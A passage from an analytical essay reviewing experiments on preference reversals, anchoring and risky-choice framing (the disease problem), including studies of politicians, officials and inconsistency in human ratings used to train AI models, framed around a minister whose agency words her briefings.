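Here α measures consistency. A person with an α of zero is equally likely to choose either bet, and one with a very large α almost always picks the bet with the higher utility. The same random process generates the values she states.

| How people valued the bets | Predicted reversals: observed | Predicted reversals: model | Opposite reversals: observed | Opposite reversals: model |
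|---|---|---|---|---|
| In money | 45.0% | 20.6% | 2.7% | 20.3% |
| As a chance of winning $80 | 15.7% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 16.5% |

The model fails badly for money values, where it implies about as many reversals in the opposite direction as in the predicted one. It is nearly exact for values stated as chances, even though Collins and James did not use those answers to fit it. The two rows cover partly different bets, but on the one pair they share, predicted reversals fell from 48% to 22% when people stated values as chances instead of money.

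This fits the Warwick results better than the paper's title might suggest. Collins and James's explanation also requires the method of asking to have an effect, with noise explaining only what remains. Their estimates for individual people fit poorly with the idea of a fixed wish. People who were erratic under one method tended to be erratic under the others, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.64. But people who looked cautious under one method were no more likely to look cautious under another (−0.16 to −0.03). If people were reporting one underlying attitude to risk with some error, it should carry over between methods. With a sample of 60, the study could have missed a weak link, but probably not a strong one.

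Closer agreement between two methods did not mean better answers. Collins and James included two checks with obvious answers, such as the value of a guaranteed $12. Ignoring near misses, 17% of people failed both checks when answering in money. When people traded cash for a chance of a prize, 30% failed both, even though this method produced fewer reversals. If an auditor finds that the minister's choices match her stated chances, both methods may be leading her into similar mistakes.

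### People who know they are unsure

Response times offer another way to look for noise, because people usually take longer to choose between options they find nearly equal. A small error in pricing can reverse the order of two bets only if their values are close, so if such errors cause reversals, people should choose more slowly when a reversal occurs. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, found that they did. In a second experiment, people ranked the bets instead of pricing them. Predicted reversals became rare, but the choices involved in the remaining reversals were still slow. The researchers conclude that imprecise values make reversals possible, and that overpricing of the $ bet makes most of them go in one direction.

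That division is sensible, but it can't cover everyone. The 85 people at Warwick who chose the P bet eight times out of eight don't seem to have been nearly indifferent. Slow choices are also ambiguous evidence, because a person comparing two close values would take a long time, and so might a person who had no values yet and was working them out.

In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) let people reveal that they were unsure. They offered 175 students in Dalian, China, a series of choices between a bet and an alternative, such as a sure sum. A student could pay ¥0.10 to choose for herself, or let a computer pick an option at random for free. The P bet offered a 70% chance of ¥24, and the $ bet a 25% chance of ¥80.

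Someone with an exact value in mind for a bet should rarely let the computer choose for her. A random pick costs her half the difference between the options on average, so she should pay the fee to choose for herself whenever they differ by more than ¥0.20. She would then leave the decision to chance only over a range of sure sums about ¥0.40 wide. The actual ranges averaged ¥1.35 for the P bet and ¥4.74 for the $ bet, and 64.6% of students let the computer decide at least twice in the same task. The ranges also tended to be wider for students who said they were less sure of their choices. Many people apparently know that there is a range of options between which they have no definite preference.

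Shi and colleagues then tested whether this imprecision could explain reversals. They simulated their experiment a million times, assuming that one imprecise preference governed both choosing and valuing. Depending on the exact rule, between 10% and 25% of the simulated students reversed their preference, and reversals in the predicted direction were at most 1.67 times as common as opposite ones. Among the real students, 47.5% reversed, and reversals in the predicted direction were about nine times as common. When the simulations used separate random processes for choosing and valuing, the share who reversed was much closer, at 40% to 43%, but the simulations still understated the imbalance between the two directions.

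An auditor could make some use of an option like this, because if the minister would let a computer pick between the two programmes, the agency does not drift by running either. But the auditor would have to be careful about applying the minister's answer elsewhere. Some students gave ranges for the two bets that did not overlap, which implies a clear preference, yet half of them still switched between the bets when they chose nine times.

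### Non-attitudes and the ratings that train AI

In all these experiments, people were at least thinking about something they might win. Survey researchers have long worried about people who answer without having any view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that the same people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. He concluded that many of them had answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Unlike noisy reports of a preference, they do not reveal a preference when averaged.

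Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a language model's responses and developers train the model to produce responses that people would judge favourably. Ghafouri and colleagues divide the judgments into four types:

| Type of response | What lies behind it | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
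| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people rated responses from AI systems. The researchers found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had judged responses to very similar prompts, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This rate is unreliable, partly because the AI's responses were different in more than half of the 136 pairs, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. The researchers also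 report a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold but found 43,933 pairs and a rate of 55%, and they don't explain the difference.

The best evidence comes from 44 pairs in which the prompt, the response and the AI model were all identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They mainly judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they classified all 18 pairs involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. Nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable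 constructed preference can produce the same scores.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as an effect of wording. But nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so we don't know how much the scores would have varied if the wording had stayed the same.

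The averages help separate the two explanations. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, so noise could explain the differences. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that the wording shifted scores in one direction. However, one request mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and the other maximizing power output, so some readers may have seen a real difference between them.

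Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers would train on. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and gave each person an inconsistency ratio:

variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings of the same size

The half of raters with lower ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. This is hard to interpret, because the ratio compares ratings of different requests. Someone who carefully distinguished mild from serious requests on the same theme would look less reliable than someone who condemned them all equally.

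Ghafouri and colleagues' main result is that removing the more inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and checked whether most of them scored it above 50. Verdicts flipped for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They do not show how they got 18.6% from these counts. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 flips would be about 11%, while 17 and 11 together would be 18.7%. The 11% figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of filtering, though some borderline verdicts would presumably flip with any half of the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better model.

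### Consistent answers from an arbitrary number

Consistency tests can expose answers that have no stable basis, but consistent answers can still be misleading. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, even if the developers meant something else. More seriously, people can answer consistently from a starting point unrelated to what they want.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether she would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number. She then stated the most she would pay for it, knowing she might really have to buy something. Depending on the product, students with above-median digits offered 57% to 107% more than those with below-median digits. For a cordless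 keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16.

The students' answers still made sense relative to each other. Nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. In another experiment, people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

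Later studies mostly found weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found a very weak effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and none for gambles. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But *Anchoring and cognitive ability* (Bergman, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2010) reproduced the effect with consumer goods, though it was smaller among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability.

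The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how far an arbitrary number would move a minister. The arbitrary numbers in the experiments also left the students' rankings of the products largely intact, so an auditor might reasonably trust the order of the minister's priorities more than the sums she attaches to them. But if the first budget figure in the agency's briefing influenced her, her later budgets could all be in sensible proportion to it. Comparing those budgets with one another would not reveal the influence, because the auditor would never see the budgets the minister would have set after a different first figure.

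## Laboratory experiments on equivalent descriptions

An auditor who knows about anchoring can look for stray figures in a briefing. Rewording is harder to spot because the question and all the figures stay the same. Psychologists have studied rewording mainly through the problem on which the minister's outbreak is based, and they still disagree about whether its two versions mean the same thing to readers.

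### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, put the minister's choice to two groups of people, who had to treat the forecasts as exact scientific estimates. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths. Kahneman and Tversky give these results:

| Wording | People | Chose the sure programme | Chose the risky programme |
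|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved, or a one-third chance of saving all 600 | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| 400 dead, or a two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 155 | 22% | 78% |

Every option leaves 200 survivors on average, so preferring the certainty or the gamble is in itself a matter of taste. The puzzle is why that taste should depend on whether the outcomes are described as people saved or people dying.

### How the starting point changes the choice

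Kahneman and Tversky's explanation comes from prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under risk. It has three main ingredients:

- **Reference point**: people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. "Saved" suggests starting from 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain. "Die" suggests starting from no deaths, so every death is a loss.
- **Curved value function**: each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Going from nobody saved to 200 saved feels like a bigger improvement than going from 400 to 600.
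- **Loss aversion**: a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Most of a group of undergraduates refused to stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30.

Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, quotes a value function that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The figures come from gambles over money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration:

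| Wording | Value of the sure programme | Value of the risky programme | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 | Sure |
| "Die" | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) = −417.7 | Risky |

Loss aversion is irrelevant to the reversal, because the 2.25 multiplies both values in the second row and the risky programme would stay ahead without it. The reversal comes from the curve and the change of starting point. With an exponent of 1, the programmes would tie under both wordings, and any exponent between 0 and 1 gives the pattern in the table. In the full theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities too little weight compared with certainty, which strengthens the preference under each wording.

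If this account is right, the minister's value function is stable, but it doesn't by itself rank the two programmes. An auditor who knew the function exactly still couldn't say which programme she wanted without knowing whether she was comparing the outcomes with 600 deaths or with none.

Prospect theory is less successful at explaining people whose choices don't fit its predictions. Kühberger points out that about a quarter of respondents under each wording chose the option the theory ranks lower, and that the theory has no account of error that could predict this share. When Huizenga and colleagues compared four formal models of the framing effect in 2023, most people's choices fitted a hybrid model.

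In a related experiment the framing led people into a choice that was clearly worse. Kahneman and Tversky asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. As the theory predicts, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the opposite pair. Adding up the outcomes shows what they had done:

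- the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760
- the unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750

The unpopular pair is $10 better whether the person wins or loses, and all 86 people who saw the totals chose it. Premise 4 fails here because the answer people give to the combined description has an obviously better claim to be their real wish. The disease problem gives no such reason to favour one answer, because rewriting one version as the other does not show that either programme is better.

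### Reading 200 as "at least 200"

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that subtraction makes the two versions equivalent only if readers take the numbers as exact. In ordinary English a number often means "at least that many", so someone who says she has ten dollars for a taxi may well have twelve.

If the minister reads "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400, the sure programme saves 200 or more in the first briefing and 200 or fewer in the second. She would then have good reason to prefer it in the first, and her switch would be compatible with a fixed wish to save lives.

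Mandel gave people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and, after they chose, asked how they had read the number. Of the respondents, 64% said "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". Judged by their own readings, 76% of people had chosen the option that saved more lives. These results are suggestive, but respondents may have picked the reading that justified their choice, and the group who answered "exactly" was small enough that an effect could easily have been missed.

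The hypothesis also accounts for a variation in which participants are told that the reason for the figures is that only 200 vaccines are available. With that explanation, 71% read "200 saved" as at most 200, and 64% read "400 die" as at least 400. These readings agree, so the two versions are equivalent for people who read them this way. Jou and colleagues had found in 1996 that the explanation removed the framing effect.

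A simpler test is to add the word "exactly". Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) report in *Exactly* that the gap between the wordings halved when Mandel did this. With the original text, 58% chose the sure programme under "saved" and 26% under "die". With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. But each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and still found a strong effect with "exactly" included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also uses the word when he runs the problem in class. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure programme when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

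Kahneman and Tversky also described a choice between gambles in two ways, and had people play for real money. In one version, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, and had to choose in advance between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 if they reached it. Of 85 people, 74% chose the sure $30. The other version gave the overall odds, which were a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, since 25% of 80% is 20%. Only 42% of 81 people chose the $30 in this version. Misread numbers seem unlikely to explain the difference, because people would have had to read $30 as "at least $30" in one version and not in the other. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people ignore the first stage and then overvalue the certainty in the second.

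The "at least" reading probably explains some of the switching in the disease problem but, on current evidence, not all of it.

### Options described by half

The disease problem also describes its options unevenly, giving both possible outcomes of the risky programme but only the survivors or only the deaths under the sure one. When Mandel added the missing outcome, writing for example that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, most people read the numbers as exact and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger had found the same in 1995, and later found that the wording changed people's ratings of the sure option but had little effect on their ratings of the risky one.

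DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, turned this into a simple scoring model. A description scores +1 if it mentions only the good side of an option, −1 if it mentions only the bad side, and 0 if it mentions both. Subtracting the sure option's score from the risky option's predicts how attractive the risk will look. When the text describes the risky option in full, the possibilities are:

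| The sure option mentions | In terms of saving | In terms of dying | Score in favour of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 200 will be saved | 200 will not die | −1 |
| Both | 200 will be saved and 400 will not | 400 will die and 200 will not | 0 |
| Deaths only | 400 will not be saved | 400 will die | +1 |

The classic experiment compares "200 will be saved" with "400 will die". Comparing "400 will not be saved" with "200 will not die" reversed the effect, as predicted. An agency could therefore push the minister towards the risky option while writing only about saving people, and an auditor who looked only for alarming verbs would miss it.

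DeKay and Dou tested 18 combinations of descriptions on 906 people online and 521 students. The scores predicted people's choices well but did not fully account for the framing effect. Even when the descriptions of both options were complete, the effect was about half its usual size. This result surprised DeKay and Dou, and came from only 97 people. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026), DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 Americans, 477 of whom read complete descriptions, and found the effect again.

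Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed in 1991, has the same difficulty. It holds that people reduce numbers to their gist, so they see a choice between "some people will be saved" and "some will be saved or no one will". The certain option then looks better when the outcomes are described as lives saved and worse when they are described as deaths. This is a plausible account of the standard problem, but neither version of the theory fully explained the effect in DeKay and Dou's tests.

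For the minister, complete descriptions are cheap and worth having. They cannot guarantee that she would give the same order whichever briefing she read.

### What a choice of words tells the reader

Even a complete description has to use some verb, and the choice of verb may be informative. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie developed this argument in 2006. Speakers tend to describe something by whichever property is higher than they expected. A person is more likely to call a glass half full if she expected it to be empty. A listener who knows this can learn something from "half full" that she could not learn from "half empty", although each phrase is true exactly when the other is. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

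Some invented numbers show how a sensible reader might respond. Suppose half of all health programmes do better than officials expected. The agency writes about lives saved in 80% of those cases, and in 40% of the cases where a programme does worse. Then:

- after reading "saved", the chance that the programme beat expectations is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%
- after reading "die", it is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

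A minister who liked the programme better after reading "saved" would be reasonably inferring what counts as a good result, or what the writer recommends, so her wishes need not have changed. The two briefings would give her different information, which would make the supposed equivalence framing a kind of emphasis framing.

This is a serious objection to premise 3. It might also explain the effect DeKay found with complete descriptions, since these still had people being saved in one version and dying in the other. It is less clear that it explains the original result. The forecasts in the disease problem are presented as exact estimates, so a hint that 200 survivors is better than expected shouldn't change the number of survivors. The hint could still matter to someone who cares about doing well by some standard, or who wants to follow an expert's implied advice.

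*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes errors, which violate a norm of rationality in an experiment, from mistakes, which have consequences in ordinary conditions. Inferring meaning from a speaker's choice of words may be an error in the laboratory, where the experimenter assigned the words at random, and still serve people well in conversation. But if the agency chooses its words to get the minister to approve the programme, the same habit would lead her to infer wrongly that the programme had beaten expectations.

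To fix this, the briefing could state the hint openly by saying what similar programmes have achieved and which one the agency recommends. If the minister's answer then stopped depending on the verb, the verb had probably affected her answer by leaking information, and her underlying wish could be intact.

### Knowing that two descriptions fit the same act

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects even in people who know that both descriptions are true of the same thing. Kühberger summarizes Bermúdez's 2022 argument with the example of the Greek king Agamemnon, who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon can see the killing as following Artemis's will or as murdering his daughter, and he knows that both descriptions fit the same act. Each brings out a real reason, one for the act and one against it. Bermúdez thinks it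 can be perfectly rational for Agamemnon to value the act differently under the two descriptions.

This argument is persuasive in Agamemnon's case because piety and fatherhood are different considerations, and neither description mentions both. The same could be said of describing welfare payments as humanitarian aid or as public spending. But as Kühberger objects, it is harder to find different reasons in a pair like "70% success" and "30% failure". The disease problem falls in between. "200 saved" might suggest a duty to rescue the people one can, and "400 will die" might suggest a refusal to give up on anyone, but respondents may have had nothing like this in mind.

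If Bermúdez's defence did apply to the minister, her switch would not be irrational, but the auditor's problem would be harder. On the other replies, she switched because of something she misread or inferred, which the agency could correct, whereas on Bermúdez's view there may be nothing to correct. Both her answers would rest on good reasons, so the auditor could not dismiss either as an error, and premise 4 would be stronger.

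### How often the effect appears

The 50-point gap in the original experiment is unusually large, but the effect is one of the more reliable in psychology. Researchers often measure such effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Kühberger's first survey of the literature, covering about 30,000 participants, found a d of 0.31 in 1998. A second survey in 2018 found 0.52 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish only positive results.

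Large coordinated studies avoid that problem by reporting every result. In the 2014 Many Labs project, 36 teams repeated the disease problem and found an effect size of 0.60, a little over half of the original. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic found an effect of 0.61 on a similar scale. In a 1999 analysis of more than 40 studies, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. In 2022, DeKay and colleagues varied almost everything else about the problem, including the probabilities, the number at risk and whether lives, money, animals or crops were at stake. The gap between the gain and loss versions averaged about 26 percentage points.

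*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports an experiment that found no clear framing effect. In the autumn of 2020, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans to imagine running their state's COVID policy, with 600 deaths a week if all restrictions ended. Support for the sure option was only about 5 points higher under the "saved" wording, and the evidence favoured no effect by about three to one.

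Gaines's data did not support the natural explanation that people think harder about a danger they are living through. The framing gap was, if anything, larger among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, at about 20 points, compared with about 6 among those who said they did not. The groups were too small for firm conclusions. Gaines had also written that the sure option would save "200 of those 600 people", which reminds readers of the total, but the answers to the version about deaths departed most from those in the original.

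Gaines's result looks like the exception. The same article compares it with 11 other estimates from six articles on experiments run in 2020. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs figure, though none matched the original 50 points. It made little difference whether the question named COVID or left the disease unspecified.

Real payoffs do not reliably remove the framing effect. In 2002, Kühberger and colleagues found it with both real and imaginary payoffs, as long as the sums were not small. With small sums, people took the risk under either description.

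Other kinds of rewording have much weaker effects. Telling people what they gain by doing something, instead of what they lose by not doing it, has very small and mostly insignificant effects in the surveys Kühberger reviews. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for choices between a certainty and a gamble, but an agency could not expect rephrasing to change every order.

### Trusted advice and competing frames

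In most of these experiments, people read one description and could not consult anyone. A minister has advisers, and her opponents will describe the same programme in their own terms. The political scientist James Druckman studied the effects of both advice and competing descriptions in 2001. In one set of experiments, he named the programmes after political parties instead of using neutral labels. People could then follow a party they trusted, and the wording made much less difference.

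That would make the minister's orders more stable, but it would not show that she had a settled view of the programmes. She might have a settled view about whom to trust, which an auditor could use as a baseline as long as the adviser was independent of the agency.

Druckman also gave some people a sure option that mentioned both 200 saved and 400 dead. Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared in this condition, and notes that either the pair of verbs or the pair of numbers could be responsible. Gaines's experiment, which also included a combined version, is a reason for caution about treating the answer to such a balanced description as the minister's real wish. People who read the combined version were more likely to choose the sure option than people who read either of the others. If the combined wording had only cancelled two opposite biases, support for that option should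 have fallen between the levels in the other two groups, so the balanced description seems to have had a framing effect of its own.

### From two groups to one minister

Nearly all these comparisons are between different people, since each respondent usually reads only one version. If the two groups in the original experiment were alike, at least 50% of people would have changed their answer with the wording (72 − 22 = 50). The share could be as high as 94%, if 72% would have switched from the sure programme to the risky one and another 22% would have switched the other way.

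Suppose the minister ordered the sure programme after reading about lives saved, and the auditor wants to know whether she would have done the same after reading about deaths. The 1999 averages are a better guide than the original experiment. On average, 63 of every 100 respondents chose the sure gain, and between 22 and 59 of those 63 would have switched if they had read about deaths. If the minister is like the average respondent, the chance that her order depended on the wording is therefore between 35% and 94%. This range assumes that each person has one definite answer to each version, although some might have changed their minds on rereading the same one.

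Knowing more about a person would not help much in predicting how framing affects her choices. Kühberger finds no consistent link between susceptibility to framing and thinking style, and little sign that personality or skill with numbers matters. Economists can estimate what groups prefer from the percentages choosing each option under different descriptions, but DeKay warns against assuming that results from separate groups hold for individuals.

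The direct approach is to give the same person both versions. Kahneman and Tversky say that the effect survives when people answer the two questions within a few minutes of each other. But someone who has just answered one version may notice the connection and repeat her answer to be consistent. If the minister gave the same order twice, the auditor still wouldn't know what she would have ordered if she had read the second briefing first.

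## Framing experiments with politicians and officials

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or other volunteers. Ministers make decisions for a living, and voters can remove them if they make bad ones. If experience or accountability protected people from framing, premise 3 would be true of volunteers but false of principals. Several teams have tested this by putting framed questions to public officeholders or their advisers.

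### Members of parliament in three countries

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks, including the disease problem, to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. According to their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 154 members of parliament answered the disease problem in interviews and 1,557 citizens answered it online. Among the politicians, 41% took the risky option when the text described gains and 80% when it described losses, compared with 36% and 71% of citizens. The change in wording therefore raised the risky share by 39 percentage points among politicians and 35 among citizens.

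Of every 100 politicians who saw the gain wording, 59 chose the sure programme, and for at least 39 of those 59 the choice depended on the wording. If the minister resembles these politicians, the chance that her order for the sure programme depended on the wording is therefore at least 66%, compared with 35% for the average respondent. The estimate for politicians is based on only 154 people, so the true minimum could easily be much lower.

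The effect was large in Belgium and Canada. In Israel the share choosing the risky option rose from 53% to 69%, but only 29 Israelis took part, too few to tell a real effect from chance. The samples were also somewhat unrepresentative. Conservatives held 54% of the seats in the Canadian House of Commons but made up only a third of the Canadian sample. Politicians are older than the public and more often male, but comparing them with citizens of similar age and gender barely changed the overall results.

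### Existing policies, past spending and budgets

In another task, 377 politicians chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% of each. Sheffer and colleagues varied which plan they presented as the existing policy. Politicians' support for the 3% plan was 69% when it was the existing policy and 34% when the 5% plan was, a difference of about 35 points. Among citizens, the difference was 28 points.

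Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians stick to the status quo more than citizens do. The difference is small. Overall, 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose the existing plan, and the margins of error overlap. Favouring an existing policy may also be sensible, because changing course has costs. But an agency often has some choice about which option to describe as the existing policy. If a temporary programme is about to expire, the agency could present renewal as carrying on as before, or expiry as what the law already provides.

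The third task concerned sunk costs, which are past spending that can't be recovered. A government had put $500 million into a loan programme for small businesses and got back either $50 million or $200 million less than planned. The department running it now wanted another $100 million. Of 382 politicians, 84% voted to extend the programme, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to keep funding a failing programme because of money already spent.

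That reading is doubtful, because the department's officials projected that the extension would earn back both the new $100 million and the whole shortfall, so anyone who believed them had a good reason to vote yes. People trying to recover past losses should also have been more willing to continue when the loss was larger, but the politicians' support was 86% after the small shortfall and 81% after the large one. The politicians may have trusted the department's forecast more than citizens did, which would be a different weakness, and possibly a worse one, for a principal who relies on her agency's forecasts.

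*Understanding Micro-Level Budgeting Behavior* (2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 1,825 people who work on municipal budgets in the Netherlands. Anchors, irrelevant budget labels and an emphasis on gains all shifted the participants' preferred budgets. Participants also overspent on items that attracted media attention. The anchoring result matters because studies with ordinary participants had cast doubt on how strong anchoring effects are. Presenting the information as infographics showed some promise as a remedy.

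### Accountability and having to justify an answer

In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a modified disease problem to 440 serving municipal politicians in the United States. Politicians might answer survey questions carelessly because nobody will hold them to the answers, so the experiment reminded some of them that the decision would be public and could affect their re-election. The wording still changed their choices. The reminder led to more risk-taking, but only among those who wanted to run again.

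This doesn't show that accountability protects anyone from framing. If a reminder of accountability raised risk-taking from 40% to 50% under the gain wording and from 70% to 80% under the loss wording, the gap between the wordings would still be 30 points. In the three-country study, stressing accountability had no clear effect on how often politicians took the risk (54%, against 60% without it).

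Having to give reasons is also different from being reminded of voters. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested its effect directly, though on a different bias. They showed Danish city councillors a table of satisfaction figures for two providers of care for the elderly, from which they could work out that one provider satisfied 83.0% of users and the other 74.7%. When the table identified one provider as municipal and the other as private, councillors often misread it in favour of the sector they already preferred. They found the right answer 92% of the time when it fully suited their views and 57% when it fully contradicted them.

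Christensen and Moynihan told other councillors in advance that they would have to defend their answer to someone who disagreed. The gap grew to 54 points. Among members of the public it shrank from 51 points to 34, though the reduction was only marginally significant. Laziness does not explain the councillors' result, since a similar requirement in a separate experiment about schools made them spend 21% longer reading the figures. Further analysis suggested that the effect came from councillors with at least five years in office. They may have learned to treat a request for reasons as a request to defend their position.

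Asking the minister to justify her order might not make it more accurate, but it might make it more consistent with her political views, which is a mixed result for an auditor. A councillor who favours public provision whatever the figures show is misreading the evidence, but she plainly had a settled attitude before she was asked. Politicians probably have no such attitude about gambling with 600 lives, which may be why the wording sways them so much. The minister's agency would presumably find her harder to sway on issues she has campaigned on for years.

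### The officials who advise

Ministers rely on staff to notice what is wrong with a briefing. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), which then ran Britain's foreign aid, around the time of the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The survey included a version of the disease problem with 12,000 people at risk. Respondents had to say which treatment the health authorities should use, which is close to the advice such staff give at work. Among the 2,591 who answered, 22% recommended the risky treatment when the outcomes were described as people saved, and 65% when they were described as deaths.

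The two texts were not strictly equivalent. The "saved" version never said that the other people would die, so a reader could assume that some would recover. Each version described only one side of the sure treatment's outcome, as the original problem does, which probably widened the gap. Health specialists chose the risky treatment about as often as their colleagues, but they made up only around 4% of the staff, and this comparison does not show whether the wording affected them less.

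Banuri and colleagues then tested the effect of discussion. At a retreat for DfID economists, 81 people answered alone in the morning, and in the afternoon 39 pairs answered the same questions together. After discussion, accuracy rose by 12% on a table of minimum wage data that many staff had misread in line with their politics, though practice may explain some of the gain. Discussion did not reduce the framing effect in the disease problem, where the gap between the wordings was 17 points before discussion and slightly larger afterward.

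Banuri and colleagues suspect that discussion helps when someone can point out a right answer, and the disease problem has none. Another possible reason is that both members of a pair had read the same version, describing either deaths or lives saved, so neither could tell the other how the options looked in the other wording. A minister's advisers would be in the same position if they had all read the agency's briefing. One adviser who had read the other version might help more than several colleagues who had read the same one, but this experiment didn't test that.

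In *Choice in politics*, Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015) asked whether the kind of expertise that governments recruit for makes a difference to framing effects. Their 127 participants were students and professionals, and only about 6% were public officials. Participants chose between sure and risky options in three invented European policy decisions, about a €6 billion bailout, a trade agreement and jobs in an industry facing liberalization. In the bailout decision, 25% chose the risky option when the text described how much money would come back, and 65% chose it when the text described how much would be lost.

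People with at least five years of university study and some work experience were not consistently harder to sway. The wording shifted their answers by 52 points on the bailout, 36 on trade and 11 on jobs, compared with 28, 4 and 39 for everyone else. The groups were small, so these differences could well be due to chance.

Kuehnhanss and colleagues also repeated a 1988 question about trading inflation against jobs, in which the same outcome is described as either 10% unemployment or 90% employment. In the original, 64% chose the option with more jobs when they read about unemployment, and 46% when they read about employment. In the repeat, the figures were 53% and 44%, and neither differed significantly from an even split. This does not confirm the original result, but the difference was in the same direction, and a sample of 127 people is too small to rule out an effect of the original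 size.

### Signs that politicians do somewhat better

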